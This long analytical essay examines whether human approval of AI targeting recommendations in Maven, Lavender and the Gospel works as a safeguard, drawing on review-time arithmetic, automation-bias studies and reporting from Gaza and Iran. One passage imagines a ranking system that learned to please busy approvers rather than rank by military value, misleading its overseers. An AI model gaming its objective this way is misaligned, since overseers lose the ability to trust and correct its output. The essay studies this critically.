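The time needed to check inputs is the number of targets times the number of data points behind each target times the seconds spent on each data point. The time needed to test conclusions is the number of targets times the length of each test. If an army doubles its sensor data, checking the inputs takes twice as long and the number of pairs of data points quadruples, but testing the conclusions takes the same time as before.

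Checking a random sample of records is a good way to learn how reliable a database is overall, but a poor way to protect a particular target. If one false record out of 2,000 is decisive, a random sample of 100 has a 5 percent chance of including it. At ten seconds a record, checking the sample takes about 17 minutes, longer than the look at the image. It would be much better if the system listed the five records that mattered most. A reviewer could check those in under a minute at the same rate, but this only works if the list reflects how the system reached its result, which large models cannot guarantee.

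The ten minutes don't include the wait for a new satellite or drone image, which may be hours. A photograph that shows children in a courtyard or laundry on a line can reveal that a record is years out of date, which was reportedly the problem behind the strike on the school in Minab. But a photograph usually can't show what is inside a closed warehouse, and the check isn't independent if the same detection software labels the new image and the reviewer reads only the label. Still, checking a new image is practical for an army and gives the reviewer a real chance to refute the recommendation.

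### When no image can settle it

This solution works only if the conclusion has visible consequences, and membership of an armed group often has none. The conclusion about Christo is inferred from calls, contacts and movements. A new photograph of him would show a man of thirty, as the old one did, and the drone's video of people with boxes doesn't show which of them, if any, belongs to an army. Somebody might see him fire a weapon, or a trustworthy person in the town might know him, and either would help test the inference. But an army can't get such evidence in ten minutes for each name on a list.

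A case from Gaza shows that a person's membership in an armed group can stay uncertain even after a strike. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports on an attack in May 2024 that hit two young men along with the parents and three sisters of Mohsen Obeid. The newspaper concluded that an Israeli AI system had "almost certainly" given the two men a high suspicion score. Obeid said his family had no links to any faction. A neighbour later told him that he had seen the two men enter the house and that they were "presumably from the resistance".

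An approver can't tell from a system's overall error rate whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, writes that Israeli forces largely ignored a 10 percent false positive rate in Lavender, a system they used to identify alleged militants in Gaza. That could mean that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, but in statistics it usually means that the system wrongly flags one in ten of all non-militants. In a population of 100,000 adults with 2,000 militants, all of whom the system finds, the usual statistical meaning implies that it would also flag 9,800 civilians, nearly five for every militant. Even if only one in ten people on the list were a civilian, the approver wouldn't know from the rate which one.

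When a system proposes people as targets because of their supposed affiliation, the approver has to go back to the inputs, where checking takes the most work and one misunderstood relationship can appear as three confirmations. The human in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard for these targets than for buildings or vehicles. An army may demand more evidence before it attacks a person, but another intercepted call or photograph near a base is the same kind of evidence and doesn't test whether affiliation can be inferred from it.

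### Can an overseer know what the system is optimising?

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz published an essay in MIT Technology Review in April 2026. Its Italian version, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (Maoz, 2026), calls it an illusion that people can intervene in a war based on AI, because nobody fully understands how the AI works inside. An overseer can't know what such a system is optimising, so approving its output falls short of controlling it. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, summarises Maoz as saying that the debate over humans in the loop is a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what people intend it to do.

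His point applies to more than false records. Imagine a system that has learned to rank targets from a record of past approvals. Its buyers wanted a ranking by military value, but it has learned to predict which proposals busy officers accept, so targets with tidy, familiar files rise to the top. An approver looks at a fresh image of the top-ranked warehouse and sees missiles being unloaded. The next ten recommendations are also accurate. The test finds nothing wrong with any of them, but it doesn't reveal that the list is in the wrong order and leaves out targets that should be on it.

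The reply's title states the alternative, which is to study behaviour and leave meaning aside. This seems right for a claim of fact, such as whether a warehouse holds missiles, because independent evidence can test it. A ranking needs different tests. Staff can compare the system's lists with those of officers who worked without it, or change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the order changes. They have to do this across many cases before operations begin, and cannot do it at the moment of approval. The results hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that tools to detect most AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, generally don't exist yet.

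Maoz is largely right about the lone approver, who sees one recommendation at a time and can't infer the system's objective from it. "Illusion" is too strong a word for oversight by an organisation that tests the system repeatedly and can switch it off. But that protection comes from the organisation's testers and engineers, not from one officer's approval.

### The comparison with human staff

Officers can fairly object that commanders have always approved staff work they could not recheck. The cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people, according to Probasco, and no general could have retraced all their work. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further and says that mandatory human control has never been standard practice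 when people delegate to tools and machines.

Human staff work was also full of errors. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before these systems, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how air-strike planners keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and how different commands may hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list and another works from an old copy, aircraft may bomb a site the army had already decided to spare. A single shared system would prevent such mistakes. Comparing AI with careful human review therefore requires evidence that the review was careful.

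The difference is that a commander can test staff work by asking questions, without repeating the work himself. If he asks an analyst how she knows that the man with the phone is the man in the house, she can name the record she relied on, admit that she never saw the original, say what would change her mind, and go and find out. He may remember that she was wrong last month, and he can ask the same question of a colleague who used other sources.

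A language model will also answer questions, and faster than an analyst. But its explanation is another output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the recommendation. People also misstate their own reasoning, so this is a difference of degree. The model mostly lacks the analyst's ability to look for information outside the file. Unless someone gives it new information or connects it to a sensor, its second answer rests on the same records as its first.

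In other ways a model is easier to test than a person. Staff can delete one record and run the model again to see whether the score changes. They can also run it on a thousand old cases with known answers and count its mistakes. An analyst asked to reassess a case without one record would remember her first answer, and she would get tired long before the thousandth case. An army that ran these tests systematically could know more about its software's errors than commanders have known about their staff's. To do so, the army would need access to the software and a record of what went into each recommendation. The Brennan Center warns that opacity makes it hard for the military to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases.

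In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 cell, which had about 2,000. Probasco presents this as a gain in efficiency, but it also removes human checks. People in a large staff make different mistakes and sometimes notice each other's, whereas a model that misreads a certain kind of roof will misread it in every town. The 1,980 people replaced by the software also include those a commander could have asked about a particular street or source. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers, who learned through sometimes painful experience to double-check information, will do so less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". The remaining 20 would then have to ask the questions that a much larger staff used to handle, in whatever time the pace of operations allows.

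## How much time each approval gets

A simple formula gives an upper limit on the time an officer can spend on each approval:

time per decision = number of reviewers × working time ÷ number of recommendations

If four officers divide 96 recommendations among themselves over eight hours, they have 20 minutes for each. If new software sends them 960, they have two minutes. The real figure will be lower because officers also eat, attend briefings and answer the phone.

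The formula counts only the time officers spend working on a target, excluding time spent waiting for information. An officer who requests a new photograph can work on other targets until it arrives, so a target may get two minutes of attention spread over six hours. The result is also an average, so staff can spend an hour on a doubtful case by rushing the easy ones.

### Maven's thousand decisions an hour

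The best-known figures for the pace of American targeting are a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and a cell of 20 people instead of 2,000. Together they give 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000), if all 20 work on nothing else. If fewer of them share the work, each decision gets less time.

| Who decides on 1,000 recommendations in an hour | Time for each |
|---|---|
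| One commander alone | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 people, two of whom must agree on each | 36 seconds |
| 20 people, one for each decision | 72 seconds |
| Five cells of 20 people | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 people | 2 hours |

Both figures come from Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps, but the study does not combine them. The corps had already achieved the staffing figure in exercises, while a thousand decisions an hour was a goal army leaders hoped to reach. Probasco describes that goal as one for "firing units", in the plural, and does not say that one cell of 20 would make all the decisions. The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* linked the two figures, and Khlaaf cited them together on PBS. CSIS, as well as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, have since repeated the staffing comparison, but they take it from the same study.

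Khlaaf spoke of selecting a thousand targets an hour, whereas Probasco's thousand decisions include "choosing and dismissing" them. If the 20 people dismiss 900 proposals in ten seconds each, they use two and a half of their 20 combined working hours and have more than ten minutes for each of the other 100, which is long enough to study a fresh image. The 72 seconds are the average time available per decision if a single cell had to meet the goal, not a measurement of how American officers approve strikes.

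According to GZERO Media (2026), a more recent estimate by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, is that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day with them. The higher figure is about 208 an hour, a fifth of the army's goal. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target at the old rate and just under six at the new one. But GZERO Media doesn't give the number of reviewers, and officers don't necessarily approve every target the system "processes".

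Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, but the formula gives only the time available for each approval, and people may use less.

### A thousand targets in a day

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran and more than 2,000 within the first week. A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long each approval took.

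Armed forces can prepare targets long before they attack. If analysts spend a year studying 1,000 radar stations and command posts, and a commander then orders strikes on all of them in one night, each target may have had days of review or almost none. To find out, one would need to know when each target entered the list, when somebody last checked it, and how many people checked it. One would also need the number of proposals that officers rejected, because a count of strikes leaves those out.

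The kinds of targets struck during the campaign suggest that much of the first day's list was prepared well in advance. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Factories and headquarters don't move, so planners could have studied many of these sites for years. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, a third of the opening day's number, which would fit a military that began with a stock of prepared targets. Surprise and the number of aircraft available on the first day could also explain the difference.

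CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Cooper, quoted by Bloomberg, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, planners in 2003 managed about half as many without Maven, and the software made far less difference to a prepared opening attack than CSIS claims.

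Preparation doesn't guarantee that a target is still valid, as the strike on the school in Minab that day showed. But time is likely to be shortest later in a war, when staff have used up the prepared list and must find new targets, which nobody can have vetted before the war. The Arms Control Association reports that Maven, working with Claude, can go through damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes.

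### What Lavender and the Gospel did

The most detailed accounts of how long approvals took come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used two decision support systems after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people.

A 2024 Washington Post investigation of both systems, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the Gospel as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search satellite images, intercepted messages and social networks, then give the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An intelligence analyst vets each proposed target, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on media reports, says the Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military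 attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

Two former insiders have said on the record how much faster the Gospel produces targets than people do. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that it provides about 200 targets in seven to ten days, which would take 20 to 30 intelligence officers around 300 days. The Gospel is 730 times as fast as the analysts by Kohavi's numbers and 30 to 43 times as fast by Mimran's, so these are evidently rough estimates. By Mimran's estimate, each target used to take 30 to 45 days of one officer's work.

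On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said it was using AI to select many of them.

Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes that it, or a tool based on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabeled learning. The software identifies traits shared by people the military already regards as militants, then searches for those traits in a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. These traits may include sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones repeatedly. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

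The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. explained that the number rose and fell with the rating threshold. The figure counts potential targets, not people the military attacked.

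### Twenty seconds

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the Israeli military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior militants, and only after officers had cross-checked the evidence of their rank and established where they lived. In 2023 it allowed the bombing of any member of Hamas's military wing at home. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that the system had correctly identified 90 percent of them. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

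B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, and hearing the target's voice was enough. The reasoning was that the armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers still had to consider the expected harm to civilians before a strike, but nobody checked again whether the man was a militant.

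This check can't detect when Lavender has wrongly marked a man. B. said that most of its mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, any of whom would pass the check. Listening to the voice for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not help, so the review was poor more because of what officers had to check than because of how long they took.

Staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the much-quoted error rate of 10 percent means that about one in ten people on the list was not a militant. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. The share was probably higher whenever officers lowered the threshold, and the sample can be no more reliable than the staff's judgement of who belonged to Hamas.

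The Post's sources gave a wider range of times, saying that vetting a proposal from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. They described a "target factory" where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. Before the war, analysts who maintained the target bank had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Two people told the Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

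The military cut the requirement for human sources, and so gave up the kind of evidence most likely to show that a phone had changed hands.

Most of what is public about review times and loosened rules comes from people neither publication named. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Some of their claims are better supported than others. Several of Abraham's sources described the check that the target was male, and so did someone who spoke to the Post, although the two publications may have interviewed some of the same people. The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone. Abraham said in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, but other sources can do little to confirm one officer's estimate of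 his own working habits.

The accounts also conflict on how long the practice lasted. One officer told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Yet the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists supposedly came about two weeks into the war, and Abraham said in the podcast that checking whether the target was male remained the only check for many months. It is therefore impossible to say how many people died after such a review.

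### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require them to assess the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

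The Israeli military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. That tool may or may not be Lavender, but a system that rates people by their suspected links to militants does more than look up records.

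The part about independent examination is harder to assess. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two sides partly agree, and that the main question is whether anyone analyses and vets the targets after the machine's initial analysis. If a directive required this but officers under pressure neglected it, both the statement and much of the testimony would be true. But Abraham's sources say the military itself dropped the requirement for junior militants, which directly contradicts the statement. Copies of the orders from October 2023, or a log of how long analysts kept each file open, could show who is right. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

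The Israeli military has described a better procedure for the Gospel, in which it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. This would be a serious check if analysts reached their conclusions before seeing the system's recommendation, but agreement is much weaker evidence if they see it first.

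### Targets that move

In Ukraine, the number of targets and the speed of engagements strain the people who operate drones and artillery. Adding staff relieves only part of this, because a moving target may leave before it can be hit. In a hypothetical case, a Ukrainian drone crew spots a howitzer that will drive off in two minutes. If the gun crew needs 45 seconds to aim and the shell takes another 45 to arrive, the approver has 30 seconds to decide, even with no other targets to review. An approver gets either the time the workload allows or the time left before the gun crew must start aiming, whichever is shorter.

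Thirty seconds may be enough for this decision. The question is narrow, as it was for the fighter pilot. The crew can see the howitzer on live video and only has to decide whether it is an enemy gun. Thirty seconds would not be enough to find out whether a family is sheltering in the barn beside it. The formula also doesn't account for the crew getting tired after hours of such decisions.

### The machine's output and the commander's demand

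Reviewers may run short of time because the software sends them too much or because a commander wants too many strikes. A large output reduces the time for each review when somebody has to answer every recommendation, as with Manson's targeter, or when the commander expects staff to work through the whole list. But if a system proposes 500 targets and the commander wants ten, staff can examine the most promising 20 or 30 and leave the rest unread.

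In Gaza, most of the evidence points to demand for more targets. B. said he and his colleagues were under constant pressure to bring more targets, and that on days when they ran out, they attacked people with lower scores. Another officer told Abraham he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Abraham said in the podcast that one source had told him the military put quantity before quality, and that this led it to target private houses, because every suspected militant has one.

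Lavender's output wasn't what limited B. to 20 seconds per person. If he checked 60 people a day at that pace, the checks took him 20 minutes in total, though he surely had other duties. The full list was manageable too. If the target factory's 300 soldiers had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have given each of the 37,000 people an hour in about 15 days. An hour may well be too little to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, but it is 180 times as long as B. took, and the military could have made that time by attacking more slowly or attacking fewer people.

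Some officers defended the choice. One told Abraham that there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant isn't worth an analyst's hours. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that the machine kept grief out of the decision, but it could still mark the wrong man. The first officer accepted that civilians would die as a result of saving analysts' time.

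But the software made this demand possible. When a target took 30 to 45 days of an officer's work, no commander could have had hundreds of new ones a week. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, argued in a pseudonymous book that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. That bottleneck had also limited how many people the military could attack by mistake.

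Faster software could instead give reviewers more time. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour, because it brings the data together on one screen. Suppose analysts spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 gathering data and three analysing it, in line with Cukor's estimate for the old way of working. If software cuts the gathering to two minutes, the same staff can handle 20 times as many targets with three minutes of analysis each, or the same number with 98 minutes each. CSIS is right that the technology allows the longer analysis, but the commander decides how to use the time saved.

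Sometimes there was time to check a target again before the strike, but nobody did. One of Abraham's sources described a man whom the military had located at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the house at three in the morning, after he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

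## How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Even an officer with plenty of time may approve a wrong recommendation. To judge how well human approval works as a safeguard, we would need to know *m*, the share of wrong recommendations that officers approve. No armed force appears to have published that figure. The best substitutes are experiments in which researchers knew which advice was wrong and counted how often people took it.

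### Acting on a wrong prompt and missing what has no prompt

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when an officer approves a strike on a warehouse that the software has mislabeled as a missile store. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no prompt. Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. An officer who relies on the blue outlines may assume that a building without one is not a hospital, even if a clinic moved in last month. Requiring human approval for each strike lets the officer refuse, but it doesn't alert them to the clinic.

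People also reject sound advice, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), "appropriate reliance" means the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which covers both failures. An officer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will stop half of the wrong ones, but he lacks this ability because he will also stop half of the sound ones. Researchers therefore have to report both rates before anyone can say that participants were good at catching errors.

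In a much-cited early aviation study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. Those who had only the flight instruments did better. According to an abstract of the research, *Automation*, the computer modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. But when it failed to report something, people missed events they would have noticed without it.

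In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation didn't report, and just as likely to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. These results suggest that an army may not get an effective second check by requiring a second signature. They also show that people can fail to use independent evidence even when it is in plain view.

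### Reliability, workload and expertise

People are less likely to catch a system's mistake when the system has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row has learned that checking them is a waste of time and has had no practice at spotting a bad one.

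A reliable system with a complacent approver may still let fewer errors through than an unreliable system with a wary approver. But the safety then comes entirely from the software, so an army would be wrong to present the approver as the safeguard.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how difficulty, skill and knowledge of AI affect deference to a machine. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described this team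 member as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they said it had undergone extensive testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

People who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a middling background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

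These percentages show who defers to a machine, but not how often people accept a wrong recommendation. They measure willingness to change one's mind, and the advice was often correct, so changing was often the right decision.

Wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that incorrect suggestions from diagnostic software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

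### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the aircraft task again in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, participants could settle the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

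Kahn and colleagues call their findings the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The findings are also the strongest support for keeping a human in the loop. If approvers in real operations followed only one wrong recommendation in twelve, they would be a valuable safeguard.

But several features of the experiment made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver normally starts from the recommendation. The picture contained evidence that could refute the advice. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half of it was wrong. The rates also include only changed answers. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft and then received the same wrong answer from the AI had nothing to change, and doesn't seem to count as having followed bad advice.

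The two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. They also didn't test errors of omission.

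The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the system was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The description hardly affected the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are honest, but in the experiment they had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that cadets believe what their institution says about a system. If an army overstates how well it has tested its software, officers who rely on these descriptions will approve more of the software's mistakes.

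### When people distrust a machine that is right

Kahn and colleagues also report a great deal of algorithm aversion. In 44.4 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the civilians, the AI was right and the person didn't switch to its answer. This probably exaggerates distrust, because the cadet analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The paper describes a filter that keeps only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice before filtering, and the analysis covers 516.

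Accidents outside the laboratory are better examples of the problem. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Three people died in two accidents with the Patriot air defence system in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. More scepticism towards the machine might have prevented the Patriot deaths, but it would not have saved the airliner's passengers.

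In an essay for Perry World House, Lauren Kahn describes a case where the designers want no human input. The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

Whether a person improves on a machine seems to depend largely on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement armed forces describe. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between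 two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

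Identifying a vehicle in a clear image is the closest equivalent in targeting to identifying the birds. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. They looked at satellite images themselves and presumably knew what a tank looks like. Judging from someone's calls and contacts that he belongs to an armed group is more like identifying the fake reviews. Few officers have a reliable sense of what a militant's phone records look like, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule the score.

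Most of these experiments treat wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one as equally bad, or nearly so, which limits how well their results apply to strikes. If an approver rejects strikes on 30 real missile stores and stops ten on homes, the approver and software together are less accurate than the software alone, but many people would still prefer having the approver.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

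Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive an explanation of why a system proposes a course of action. A bad explanation could expose a bad recommendation, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people explanations or figures for the AI's confidence had no significant effect on average.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that explaining an AI's advice can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching its errors. The AI's advice was right in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed it 67.8 percent of the time when it was right and overrode it 43.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For those who saw both additions, the figures were 77.4 percent and 35.4 percent.

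The share of cases that people handled correctly rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because they followed more of the advice, three quarters of which was right. They didn't get any better at telling good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

Language models add persuasive prose to their recommendations. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a question, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answer. The analyses improved some answers, but with every model except one, a non-trivial number of people changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the reasons participants wrote down, the most common pattern was deferring to the analysis as an authority, which appeared in 58.9 percent of the cases the researchers coded.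 Others focused on a detail that the model had emphasised, or changed their minds after it vividly described a possible bad outcome. An intelligence summary that dwells on the damage a missile could do might well have the same effect on an officer who isn't sure the missile exists.

Some explanations do help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations made people more likely to notice that an AI was wrong. People also questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other. Two misleading explanations that agreed were especially persuasive. In targeting, though, visual and written explanations that both come from one outdated database entry will agree.

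*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that help people understand how reliable an AI system is from methods that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The first kind would show an approver why the software classified a warehouse as holding missiles, while the second would have the approver look at the warehouse.

### From the laboratory to a war

War would probably make some of these failures more common. In the aircraft task, errors were frequent, the question was simple and no commander was asking for more targets. An approver on a long shift sees mostly sound recommendations, gets tired and may never learn that an earlier approval was wrong. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

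Other differences favour real officers. They have years of training, colleagues to ask and sometimes days to study a target. The cadets had at most ten seconds, less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described in Gaza. Real officers also face far higher stakes than the cadets, who received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course points for taking part. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

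Organisations also affect how often people catch errors, which experiments on individuals don't measure. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad results will follow even if no operator is biased. For example, officers were reportedly permitted to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, and a rule like that lets errors through however good officers are at spotting them.

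So the percentages can't be applied to Gaza or Iran, where the real rates could be higher or lower. But it seems likely that people there also catch more errors when they can judge the matter themselves, since this holds for aircraft, birds and hotel reviews, and nothing about war suggests it would be different.

### What the accuracy figures for military AI measure

The number of errors that reach an approver depends on the system, and the published figures are few and old. The best known are for Maven, which recognises a tank 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow. A 2024 article on the news platform Nordot cites Bloomberg for both figures and for a comparison with soldiers, who are right 84 percent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the same comparison as a test of identifying objects, in which the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It adds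 that Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes and that its success rate dropped in other settings.

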